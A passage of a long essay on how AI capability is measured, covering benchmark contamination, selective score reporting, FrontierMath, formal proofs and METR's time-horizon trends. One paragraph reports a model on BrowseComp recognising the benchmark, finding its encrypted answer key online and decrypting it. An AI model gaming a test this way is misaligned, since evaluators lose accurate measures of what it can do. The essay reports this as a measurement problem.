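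A strong common factor, like Epoch's index, therefore ranks models only against one another. The person in this example has no single place on the models' scale, because they rank below A on the first two tests and above C on the third.

Haznitrama and colleagues also compared which versions of their tests were hard for people and for models. The pattern of difficulty for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro matched people's about as well as people's patterns matched each other. The other eight models showed little similarity to people or did relatively better where people did worse. Models may become more like people in this respect as they improve, but two models are not enough to establish a trend.

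### Realists and pluralists

People can accept all of these results and still disagree about what they mean. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces this disagreement to two ideas of what intelligence is. Realists think that a single process makes any system intelligent, that scientists can discover it, and that systems can be ranked by how closely they approach it. Legg and Hutter's formula is an example. Pluralists think that there are many such processes, that each makes sense only in its own setting, and that ranking different kinds of systems is impossible or meaningless. Kelly's 2017 essay is close to this view. The paper presents the two as ends of a spectrum, with many researchers in between.

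One example is the desert ant, which finds its way home by keeping track of the distance and direction it has traveled. This works well in an empty desert but would work badly in a forest, where landmarks are more useful. A realist would say that ants and forest animals have different solutions to the same problem, finding a good path. A pluralist would reply that the animals face different problems, and that "finding a good path" is a description people impose from outside.

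Realists and pluralists interpret the AI evidence just as differently. Realists see larger models' improvement at many tasks as progress toward general intelligence, while pluralists attribute it to developers optimizing for many benchmarks. When a model fails at something easy, realists consider it an engineering problem, but pluralists take it as a sign that the machine works in a fundamentally different way.

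Under pluralism, every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligent. Oldenburg and colleagues acknowledge that this makes nearly every surviving species intelligent, so the word explains very little. The common factor is weaker evidence for realism than it looks, because it could come from shared data and large budgets instead of a single process.

### Measuring generality instead

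*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes avoiding the dispute by measuring generality, which it defines as a model's expected performance over a wide range of tasks. This measure doesn't assume that a fixed list of tasks captures intelligence, or that a hidden property explains success.

They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One tries to do well on average across all three sports. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, so her robot fails at polo. The third looks for an underlying "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands. But the story assumes that incompatibility. If the sports all depended on speed and balance, the third engineer might do very well.

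Their definition is clearer than most definitions of intelligence, but someone still has to decide how often each task comes up, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to weighting abilities applies to it too.

Dhar and colleagues add a second measure because two models with the same average can fail in different ways, one only at the hardest tasks and the other at some trivial ones. They arrange tasks by difficulty, calculate how widely a model's successes are spread, and define generality as 1 divided by the spread. A model that solves every task up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it therefore counts as more general than one with the same number of successes scattered over easy and hard tasks.

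However, this measure is useful only for comparing models of similar ability. For a model that solves everything up to difficulty *H* and nothing harder, the formula gives a spread of √(*H*³/12), and generality is the reciprocal of the spread. A model with an *H* of 1 therefore has a generality of about 3.5, while one with an *H* of 4 has a generality of about 0.43. The second model can do everything the first can and much more, but it scores only an eighth as much.

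### What would change each side's mind

Epoch suggests testing models on unusual tasks they weren't trained for and checking whether their scores rise with general capability. If they did, even among models of similar age and size, pluralists would have to explain why separate abilities improved together without anyone working on them. If the scores were unrelated to general capability on many such tests, realists would have to accept that the common factor mostly reflects what developers choose to train. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual. Epoch also suspects that benchmarks get more attention when the best models fail them, which would bias the sample of benchmarks.

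Developers could test this more directly by training several copies of one model, each in a single field such as programming, chemistry or law, and then testing every copy in all the fields. The copies would have the same age, size and original training data, so any improvement outside a copy's own field would have to come from that training. Large gains in all the fields would favor the realists, and gains confined to the trained field would favor the pluralists.

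Whether machines can be smarter than people in general depends on whether people and models find the same tasks hard, so neither experiment would settle it. If they usually did, both could go on one scale, and Kelly's claim that "smarter than humans" has no meaning would be hard to defend. If the order of difficulty stayed very different between people and even the best models, he could accept a single ranking of machines and still deny that people have a place in it.

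## Whether test scores show real ability

Capability indexes, ability profiles and correlations between abilities are all based on test scores, so they are informative only if a model that scores higher is also better at something beyond the test. But scores have also risen because models had seen the questions, because developers tuned models to the test or published only their best results, because someone corrected faulty questions, and because models recognized the test.

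### Questions the model has seen before

A test is contaminated when its questions, or very similar ones, appear in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. Suppose a model can solve half the questions on a test and has also memorized the answers to a random 30 percent of them. It will score 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 65 percent. A better model that can solve 80 percent and has memorized the same answers will score 86 percent. Memorization raises both scores and shrinks the gap between the models from 30 points to 21.

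One way to detect contamination is to compare a model's scores on old and new questions. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones. More recently, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of finding ways to attack software, but noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra* reports that it scored only 39 percent on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Security researchers publish the flaws they find, so a model's training data can include old ones. Contamination may not explain the whole drop, because the new flaws could be harder to exploit.

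The same kind of check can also give reason to trust a benchmark. OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath and could see 28 of the 48 problems then in its hardest tier, along with their solutions. If that access had helped, OpenAI's models should have done better on those 28. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of them and 55 percent of the problems Epoch had held back. On the easier tiers, it solved 52 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 42 percent of those held back. Neither difference was statistically significant. The check therefore found no sign that access raised the scores, although a comparison of so few problems could miss a small effect.

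Another method is to alter questions in ways that shouldn't matter. Mitchell discusses an experiment in which researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, whatever the size of the kiwis. A model that uses every number in a problem might subtract 5 and answer 185. All the models in the study did substantially worse on the altered problems than on the originals.

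This was good evidence that those models relied partly on the usual form of such problems. But those models date from 2025 or earlier, so the result doesn't show how often GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 would make the same mistake. To find out, testers would need to write new distractions, because the kiwi problem is now well known and may be in the newer models' training data.

### Tuning and selective reporting on Chatbot Arena

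A developer can also train a model to do well on a particular test without giving it the answers. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in Chatbot Arena, LMArena's vote-based ranking. LMArena later said, in a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized "to optimize for human preference". LMArena also added Meta's public version to the ranking and changed its rules.

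In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analyzed about two million head-to-head votes from the ranking, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. They found that some developers had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the version they chose to release. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

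Choosing the best of many scores raises the result even if all the versions are identical, because each score includes some luck. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same Cohere model twice. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. The uncertainty was about 20 points either way, or a standard deviation of roughly 10. With errors of that size, the best of 10 identical entries would score about 15 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 20 points too high. A 20-point lead means winning only 53 percent of votes, but it can move a model up several places where scores are close together.

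Singh and colleagues also ran a simulation, but they report its results inconsistently, giving the benefit as about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena's operators replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the size of the effect depended on an arbitrary choice of how much the versions varied. They estimated the real benefit at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would disappear as new votes came in.

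I think LMArena is right that the simulation doesn't establish the size of the effect. Its answer to the experiment with identical models is weaker. The two scores were within the normal margin of error, as LMArena says, but a developer that publishes the best of many scores benefits from that error. New votes correct for luck but not for a developer choosing the version whose style voters like best, since that version really does win more votes. LMArena considers this kind of choice good because it helps developers find their best model. It is good if the goal is to measure voters' preferences, but it makes the ranking less useful as a measure of other abilities.

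The two sides also disagree about access to data. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, which includes visitors' requests and could be useful for training. To test this, they trained versions of a model on equal amounts of data, varying the share that came from the Arena. Raising the share from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed test built from similar requests, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. It did little to improve performance on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge, so the gain may not carry over to human votes. Even so, the experiment shows that a test score can double with little sign of general improvement.

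LMArena said that its policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could test privately. It promised to mark scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, if the developer had tested more than 10 versions at once. Willison was disappointed that LMArena's first public response skipped what he thought was the most interesting point, that developers could hide the scores of the versions they rejected.

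Developers can be selective in their announcements too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's score on ARC-AGI-3 as 99.9 percent, but its opening summary omits the model's much lower score with the standard software. EconoTimes (2026) adds that OpenAI gave no result for GDPval, its own test of professional work. However, according to noze, OpenAI's tables did include a weak result, with Astra in last place on Humanity's Last Exam, another difficult benchmark.

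### Faulty questions and recognized tests

Errors in a test usually lower scores because the grader rejects correct answers, so fixing them can raise scores even though the models haven't changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that a revision in June 2026 dealt with errors in 42 percent of FrontierMath's problems. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12. OpenAI had noticed more errors than expected while testing its models. Epoch then had two AI models flag suspicious problems for mathematicians to check, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report.

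A model may also work out that it is taking a test. In March 2026, Anthropic described an example from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find online. On two of them, Claude Opus 4.6 searched for a long time without success and then guessed that the question came from a benchmark. It identified the benchmark, found the encrypted answers online and decrypted them. This was impressive, but it isn't the ability BrowseComp is supposed to measure. Two questions hardly affect the total, but the problem could grow as models improve. Keeping the answers offline is a better defense than encrypting them.

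### A review of 445 benchmarks

Even an honest score on a clean test may not measure the ability the test is named after. *Measuring what Matters*, by Andrew Bean and colleagues, examined how well benchmark designers deal with this problem. The team started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine experts then chose 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a standard list of questions about each.

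| Question about the benchmark | Share |
|---|---|
| Does the paper define what it measures? | 78% |
| If so, is the definition widely agreed? | 52% |
| Does the paper offer evidence that the test measures what it claims to? | 53% |
| Does it compare models with people? | 32% |
| Does it use statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results? | 16% |
| Does it use complete real-world tasks? | under 10% |

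The 16 percent figure may be the most worrying, because the problem behind it is easy to fix. Suppose two models score 80 and 84 percent on a test of 100 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 4 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. A paper that reports only the two scores makes the second model look better than the evidence justifies.

More than a quarter of the benchmarks relied at least partly on questions that were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers.

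The review has weaknesses. When two experts assessed the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review covers no papers after 2024 and includes many benchmarks that few people use. It therefore shows that weak validation is common among published benchmarks, but each test, such as FrontierMath, has to be judged separately.

### The saturation of FrontierMath Tier 4

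Epoch created Tier 4 of FrontierMath because models were improving quickly on the first three tiers. Mathematics professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of the 50 problems. Each typically spent several weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question whose answer a computer could check. When Epoch launched the tier on July 11, 2025, the best model scored about 5 percent. All the models together had solved only three problems, each time using assumptions they hadn't fully justified. Epoch wrote that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

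After the June 2026 revision, which left 43 problems, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0 percent, Claude Fable 5 scored 90.2 and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6. Astra also solved the one remaining problem that no model had solved before. Epoch then declared the tier saturated, 14 months after its launch.

The repairs explain very little of this rise. Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 problems. Counting only the other 31 would have raised the score at launch from 5 percent to 8 percent at most. A leak is also unlikely to explain the rise, since Epoch keeps nearly all the problems private and models from OpenAI's competitors did almost as well. The models must have become far better at answering very hard mathematical questions.

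However, Tier 4 can no longer show which of the best models is better. Epoch has published two of the 43 problems and scores models on the other 41. Astra's 97.6 percent means it missed one problem, and Fable 5's 90.2 percent means it missed four. Even a much stronger model could solve only one more problem than Astra.

The format also limits what a high score means. A model submits a short program that produces the answer, and doesn't have to prove that the answer is right. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that earlier models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own. A correct answer alone would not have shown which approach a model took. Mitchell gives an older example of this problem. A program that was good at telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones relied partly on whether there was a ruler in the picture, because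 doctors often measure lesions that look dangerous.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Open mathematical problems avoid several of these difficulties. If nobody has solved a problem, its solution can't be in the training data. A model can write its proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a small program called the kernel then checks every step. As SiliconANGLE (2026) points out, this removes the need to trust the model, but a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

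A problem can seem open only because people have overlooked the solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, announced in a post that GPT-5 had solved 10 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *AI and Math State of the Art* reports that GPT-5 had instead found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloging Erdős's problems, had missed. Weil deleted the post.

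On October 6, 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results from an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 open problems, of which OpenAI describes 63 percent as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42 percent of the results. OpenAI soon withdrew three proofs, which is a good reason to give more weight to the results that a computer has checked.

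One of the checked proofs concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that determines how prime numbers are spaced. The model ruled out zeros in a quarter of the region where they might have been. On November 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full hypothesis in 17 million lines of Lean. He found the proof with Claude.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked the proof within a day. They confirmed that it proves exactly the statement in Mathlib, Lean's standard library, which experts had already examined. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independently written programs checked the logic. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the process on his university's computers and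 found no errors.

Neither contamination nor a lenient grader can explain this result. It is less clear how much of the achievement is Claude's. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof shows what an expert and a model can do together, while the October results are better evidence of what a model can do with little help.

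### From solved problems to a success rate

A list of solved problems is also a poor guide to how often a model succeeds. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that "Successes are announced and failures are not." Tao also said that companies often don't disclose the cost of their attempts or the amount of human help, and that it can be hard to tell how much of a solution was already in the literature. Adamczewski and Bloom add that different models rarely attempt the same problems.

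OpenAI's October release partly answers this complaint. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. The model therefore obtained results on about 9 percent of them, and full solutions to about 6 percent. But Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI published its prompts for only ten results.

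Adamczewski and Bloom designed a benchmark to avoid these weaknesses. Bloom chose unsolved problems that he considered especially important and difficult, and they turned these into 68 formal conjectures. Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with no internet access, no human help and a budget of $300. To succeed, it must produce a Lean proof that the conjecture is true or false. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved two, and that four other models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. So in September GPT-6 Astra could answer 40 of 41 questions on Tier 4 but settle only 2 of these 68 conjectures.

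The score is low partly because formal proofs take so much work to write. Earlier in the year, an OpenAI model settled another famous Erdős problem in an 18-page argument, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because Lean's library lacked an established theorem that the argument relied on. With bigger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra solved five of the 68 conjectures, for a total of more than $220,000. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 as solved by October 29, many of them in OpenAI's release. The benchmark compares models fairly under fixed conditions, but it underestimates what the best systems can do without those limits.

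First Proof (2026) uses human graders instead. In October it gave five AI systems ten research problems that mathematicians had already solved in at most 12 pages. The systems had 24 hours and no human help, and lost points for wrong answers. Thirty experts graded the solutions without knowing which system wrote them. On its own, Astra solved seven problems for $36, and a more elaborate system built on it solved nine for $1,888. The experts were less impressed by the writing, and judged the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions.

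### Gains in ordinary work

Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the result. Most paid work has no such check, so researchers have to compare the work itself or measure how much time AI saves.

In early 2025, METR tested whether AI sped up 16 experienced programmers working on large software projects they knew well. It randomly chose which of 246 tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19 percent longer when they were allowed to use AI, although they had expected it to save time and still believed afterward that it had saved them about 20 percent. The models of the time already did well on programming benchmarks, and those scores would not have predicted the slowdown.

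In a later trial, which METR described in February 2026, AI seemed to save time. Programmers who had taken part in the first trial finished tasks 18 percent faster with it, and new participants 4 percent faster, but both results were compatible with no effect. METR thought the results understated the benefit because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted to use it. Models have improved a lot since then, so neither trial gives a good estimate of the benefit today.

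Tests of paid work can give very different results depending on the tasks. In GDPval, professionals compare a model's work with that of an experienced person on well-specified assignments. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the person on about 71 percent of them. The Remote Labor Index, by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses whole freelance projects, such as designing a building or making a game. When the index was released in October 2025, the best system produced acceptable work on only 2.5 percent of the projects. The two months between the results can't explain such a wide gap. A freelance project requires many steps and several kinds of files, and one serious mistake can spoil it.

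Both figures are about a year old. More recent evidence also suggests that test scores overstate how useful models are at work. In Epoch's November 2026 trial, neither of the two models at the top of Epoch's index met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The trial was small and covered one organization's work, but Epoch has no obvious reason to want the models that lead its own index to fail.

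### How hard each kind of evidence is to fake

A score is easiest to inflate when the developer knows the questions, runs the test and decides whether to publish the result. Many scores in product announcements are produced this way. Public votes are a little harder to manipulate, but the Arena study shows that a developer can still select and tune the version it enters. Private questions and an independent tester rule out most of the remaining ways to inflate a score, so the rise on FrontierMath Tier 4 is good evidence of progress, despite OpenAI's partial access to the problems.

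Formal proofs of open problems are the hardest results to fake, because even a dishonest developer can't give a model a solution that doesn't exist yet or get a bad argument past the proof checker. They leave little doubt that AI has become much better at mathematics since mid-2025. We can conclude this by listing what models can do now that they couldn't do then, without needing a scale of intelligence.

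However, the strongest evidence covers the narrowest range of skills. Like METR's software tasks, mathematics is well suited to training with automatic rewards, so success in it is weak evidence that AI can manage a project or advise a client. Controlled trials at work are more relevant and fairly hard to fake, as long as someone independent runs them and publishes the failures. They are slow, though, and METR found that they become harder to run once people don't want to work without AI.

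Other professions could adapt First Proof's method. Lawyers, engineers or editors could contribute assignments they had recently finished but never published, and other professionals could grade the models' work alongside the originals without knowing which was which. This would cost more than an automatic benchmark, and the graders would sometimes disagree, but neither memorizing answers nor announcing results selectively could produce a high score.

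## Whether the size and speed of progress can be measured

New proofs and high scores on private tests leave little doubt that AI systems have improved. Kelly's denial that intelligence is growing exponentially is a claim about how much they improve and how fast. Gregory Lewis, writing in 2026 as a contractor for the research organization Forethought, thinks that no existing measure can settle that claim. A graph of AI progress needs a vertical axis on which every step up represents the same amount of improvement, and he argues that nobody has one.

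### Why "better" is easier to show than "how much better"

If one student gets six out of ten on a mathematics test and another gets four, the first is probably better at mathematics, even if the test is a rough guide, but nobody would conclude that she is 50 percent better. Lewis explains that a higher score usually indicates greater ability, but the size of the gap between two scores reflects the gap in ability only if score and ability are almost the same thing. They are in sprinting, where someone who takes 20 seconds to run 100 meters is about half as fast as a professional. Running speed also helps in soccer, but a player who runs 10 percent faster isn't 10 percent better at soccer.

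If the best AI models score 20, 40 and 60 percent on a benchmark in three successive years, their underlying ability may not have risen by equal amounts.

| If ability is proportional to | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Progress is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the score | 20 | 40 | 60 | steady |
| the square of the score | 4 | 16 | 36 | speeding up |
| the square root of the score | 45 | 63 | 77 | slowing down |

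All three rows put the models in the same order, so the ranking can't show which row is right.

### Two graphs of the same progress

The two best-known graphs of AI progress look very different. Scores on Epoch's capabilities index rise roughly in a line, while METR's time horizons rise more and more steeply. Lewis argues that they are essentially the same graph with a different vertical axis.

The table below compares METR's time horizons with index scores from a late-2025 version of Epoch AI's data. The last column starts from GPT-4's score and adds 4.1 points for every doubling of the horizon.

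| Model | Time horizon | Doublings since GPT-4 | Index score | Score at 4.1 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.5 minutes | 0 | 125.8 | 125.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 4.1 | 141.6 | 142.6 |
| o3 | 2 hours | 5.1 | 146.8 | 146.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 5.9 | 150.0 | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 6.4 | 149.9 | 152.0 |

The simple rule comes within about two points each time. Five models are too few to establish an exact formula, but they show how a straight line and a steep curve can describe the same systems.

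The equations behind the two measures explain much of this. Both use the same S-shaped curve, but Epoch publishes a model's ability directly, while METR converts it into a time horizon in minutes. Ability in METR's equation is the logarithm of that horizon, so the published number doubles each time ability rises by a certain amount. Lewis found that a model's horizon doubles for roughly every extra 6 percent of METR's tasks that it completes.

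The exponential curve depends partly on METR's arithmetic, but it is also an empirical finding. Models could have improved at tasks in an order unrelated to how long the tasks take humans, and then time horizons would have shown no clear trend. Lewis accepts that the trend is real but questions whether the minutes on METR's axis represent equal amounts of capability.

### The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6

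Lewis's best example compares two versions of one model. He gives a horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, slightly below METR's January estimate, and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. Measured in minutes, this routine upgrade was a bigger advance (426 minutes) than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5 (293 minutes).

Measured in doublings, the same upgrade looks modest. It is a gain of log₂(719/293) = 1.3 doublings, compared with about 13 from GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds, to Opus 4.5.

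The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, and on the 80 percent horizon the upgrade was only about 40 percent as large as all earlier progress. But the example doesn't depend on one unusual model, because any quantity that more than doubles in one step gains more in that step than in its entire earlier history. Anyone who measures capability in minutes has to accept this kind of result each time the horizon more than doubles.

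### Is AI improving exponentially?

Kelly wrote in 2017 that there was "zero evidence" of exponential growth in intelligence, "no matter how you measure it". The second half of that claim no longer holds. Time horizons have a true zero and have doubled repeatedly since 2019, so at least one measure of what AI can do has grown exponentially.

Whether models' intelligence has grown exponentially depends on how intelligence relates to the time people need for tasks. Lewis suggests that this time rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them, and that a less able person needs some constant multiple of a more able person's time. For instance, METR's outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as its own staff to repair the staff's software. The staff's knowledge of the software explains much of that gap, and the ratio doesn't mean that they are 5 to 18 times as intelligent. If human time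 works as Lewis suggests, a steady rise in a model's ability would appear as an exponential rise in its horizon.

Lewis doesn't claim to have proved that the logarithm is the right scale. Employers pay for labor by the hour, so someone interested in economic value could reasonably say that a model is twice as useful if it can do tasks that are twice as long.

The choice of axis also determines whether recent history fits the pattern that the futurist Ray Kurzweil described to Kelly, in which exponentially growing effort adds levels of ability one at a time. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that spending on computing, one measure of that effort, is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. The growing effort has produced roughly steady gains on the capabilities index, as Kurzweil expected, but ability measured in minutes of human work has multiplied too. Kelly can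 still say that nobody has shown exponential growth in intelligence itself, but these data don't rule it out.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Researchers can test whether progress has sped up without claiming that it is exponential. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, with a 90 percent acceleration in April 2024. Growth in time horizons accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

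The 40 percent is an increase in the rate of doubling, so it means growth faster than a steady exponential. The size of the increase depends on how one divides the data. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR's January 2026 revision, puts growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. That is 3.3 doublings a year, up from 1.6, an acceleration of more than 100 percent. The post forecast that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a large part of developers' spending on computation. METR's doubling time in November 2026 was about 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year.

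Lewis offers a rival explanation, that the tests changed as well as the models. Many new benchmarks appeared from 2024 onward, mostly in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, areas where reasoning models are strong. On average, these benchmarks separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do. Adding them may have weighted the index toward the new models' strengths and exaggerated the acceleration in progress.

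He sees a similar problem in METR's tasks. The easiest quarter are mostly single actions that take people a few seconds, and most of the rest require many actions in a row. If a model's chance of getting one action right rises from 90 to 95 percent, its chance of getting ten in a row right rises from 35 to 60 percent. Steady improvement would therefore appear to speed up once models had mastered the short tasks and moved on to the long ones, which is about where the trend steepens.

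Lewis tested how much the short tasks matter by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it passed all the short ones it had failed. Its time horizon fell by about 25 percent, even though its results had only improved. This happens because METR fits one curve to all the tasks. With no failures on the short ones, the curve becomes steeper and drops below 50 percent success at a shorter task length. So one curve doesn't fit the two kinds of task well, which supports his suspicion.

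The rest of the evidence is mixed. WeirdML, a benchmark that separates models less sharply, shows no acceleration, as Lewis would expect. But it would also show none if, as Epoch suggests, developers haven't aimed their reinforcement learning at that kind of task. Nguyen and Fithian's finding that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute ones counts somewhat against Lewis. Models should have moved through that range quickly and then slowed down, but there has been no sign of that slowdown.

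Lewis calls his own account far from conclusive. There is strong evidence that progress really did accelerate in mathematics, programming and reasoning, since reasoning models clearly do much better in those subjects than earlier models. The 90 percent figure for general capability is much less certain, because it depends on which benchmarks people happened to write.

### Scales with natural units

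Some measures avoid an arbitrary scale by using units that already mean something, such as dollars. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026 up to the time of writing. Because revenue has a true zero, this is exponential growth, and its rate has risen.

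But the acceleration could come from the mix of companies. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. Suppose a large company's revenue starts at 90 and triples every year, while a small company's starts at 10 and grows tenfold every year.

| Year | Large company | Small company | Total | Growth in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 100 | |
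| 1 | 270 | 100 | 370 | 3.7-fold |
| 2 | 810 | 1,000 | 1,810 | 4.9-fold |
| 3 | 2,430 | 10,000 | 12,430 | 6.9-fold |

The total accelerates although neither company's revenue does. Even without this distortion, revenue wouldn't measure intelligence, because sales also depend on prices, marketing and how quickly customers learn to use a product.

Games provide another natural unit, the odds of winning. Chess ratings can be converted into a strength scale with a true zero, where doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any opponent. Lewis points out that the best chess programs never lose to people, which would make their strength relative to a person practically infinite. They are certainly much better at chess, but the infinite ratio mostly reflects that they don't make the clear mistakes that lose games.

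### The comparison with thermometers

Early thermometers had many of the same problems as AI benchmarks. Mercury freezes and alcohol boils at temperatures people may want to measure, so each works only over a limited range. The two liquids also expand slightly differently, so a scale based on one differs slightly from a scale based on the other. Scientists improved their instruments and their theory of heat together, until they had a scale that didn't depend on any particular liquid.

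Lewis thinks AI testing might follow the same path, and in some ways it has an easier start than human psychology had. A researcher can reset a model, test it thousands of times without tiring it, and remove parts of it to see what changes. Pretraining loss also follows fairly regular laws as developers add data and computation, and these laws may be a first piece of a theory.

However, people disagree widely about how capable today's AI is, whereas the first users of thermometers mostly agreed about which things were hot and which were cold. Mercury and alcohol thermometers gave slightly different readings, but AI progress looks linear on the capabilities index and exponential on the time horizon. AI testing also has few fixed points like the melting of ice, which let makers in different cities check their thermometers against the same event. Benchmark designers keep choosing new tests to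 suit the latest models, so the tests that might serve as fixed points change as the models do.

The history of temperature therefore gives a reason to keep measuring, but it doesn't show that a universal scale of intelligence exists.

### How fast is AI research going at Anthropic?

Another way to judge the speed of progress is to look at evidence from inside AI companies. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring that requires direct evidence from developers.

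METR collected such evidence at Anthropic between August 12 and October 29, 2026. Its team studied internal test results, computing use, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

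*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. A rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change, and guessed that help from AI accounted for about 80 percent of it by October 2026.

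The main public evidence of acceleration is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index. Scores on it rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa adds that other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. This is an example of Lewis's problem, because the size of the acceleration depends on how the scale is spaced, even though nobody disputes that the newer models are better.

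The estimate also depends on the comparison period. Lorica notes that it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible explanations from METR: the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. For example, a company that now gains 20 points a year has doubled its pace if it previously gained 10, but its pace has risen only 1.4-fold if it actually gained 14.

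Estimates of the pace of progress also depend on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos and no lasting change of pace. Anthropic's internal models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

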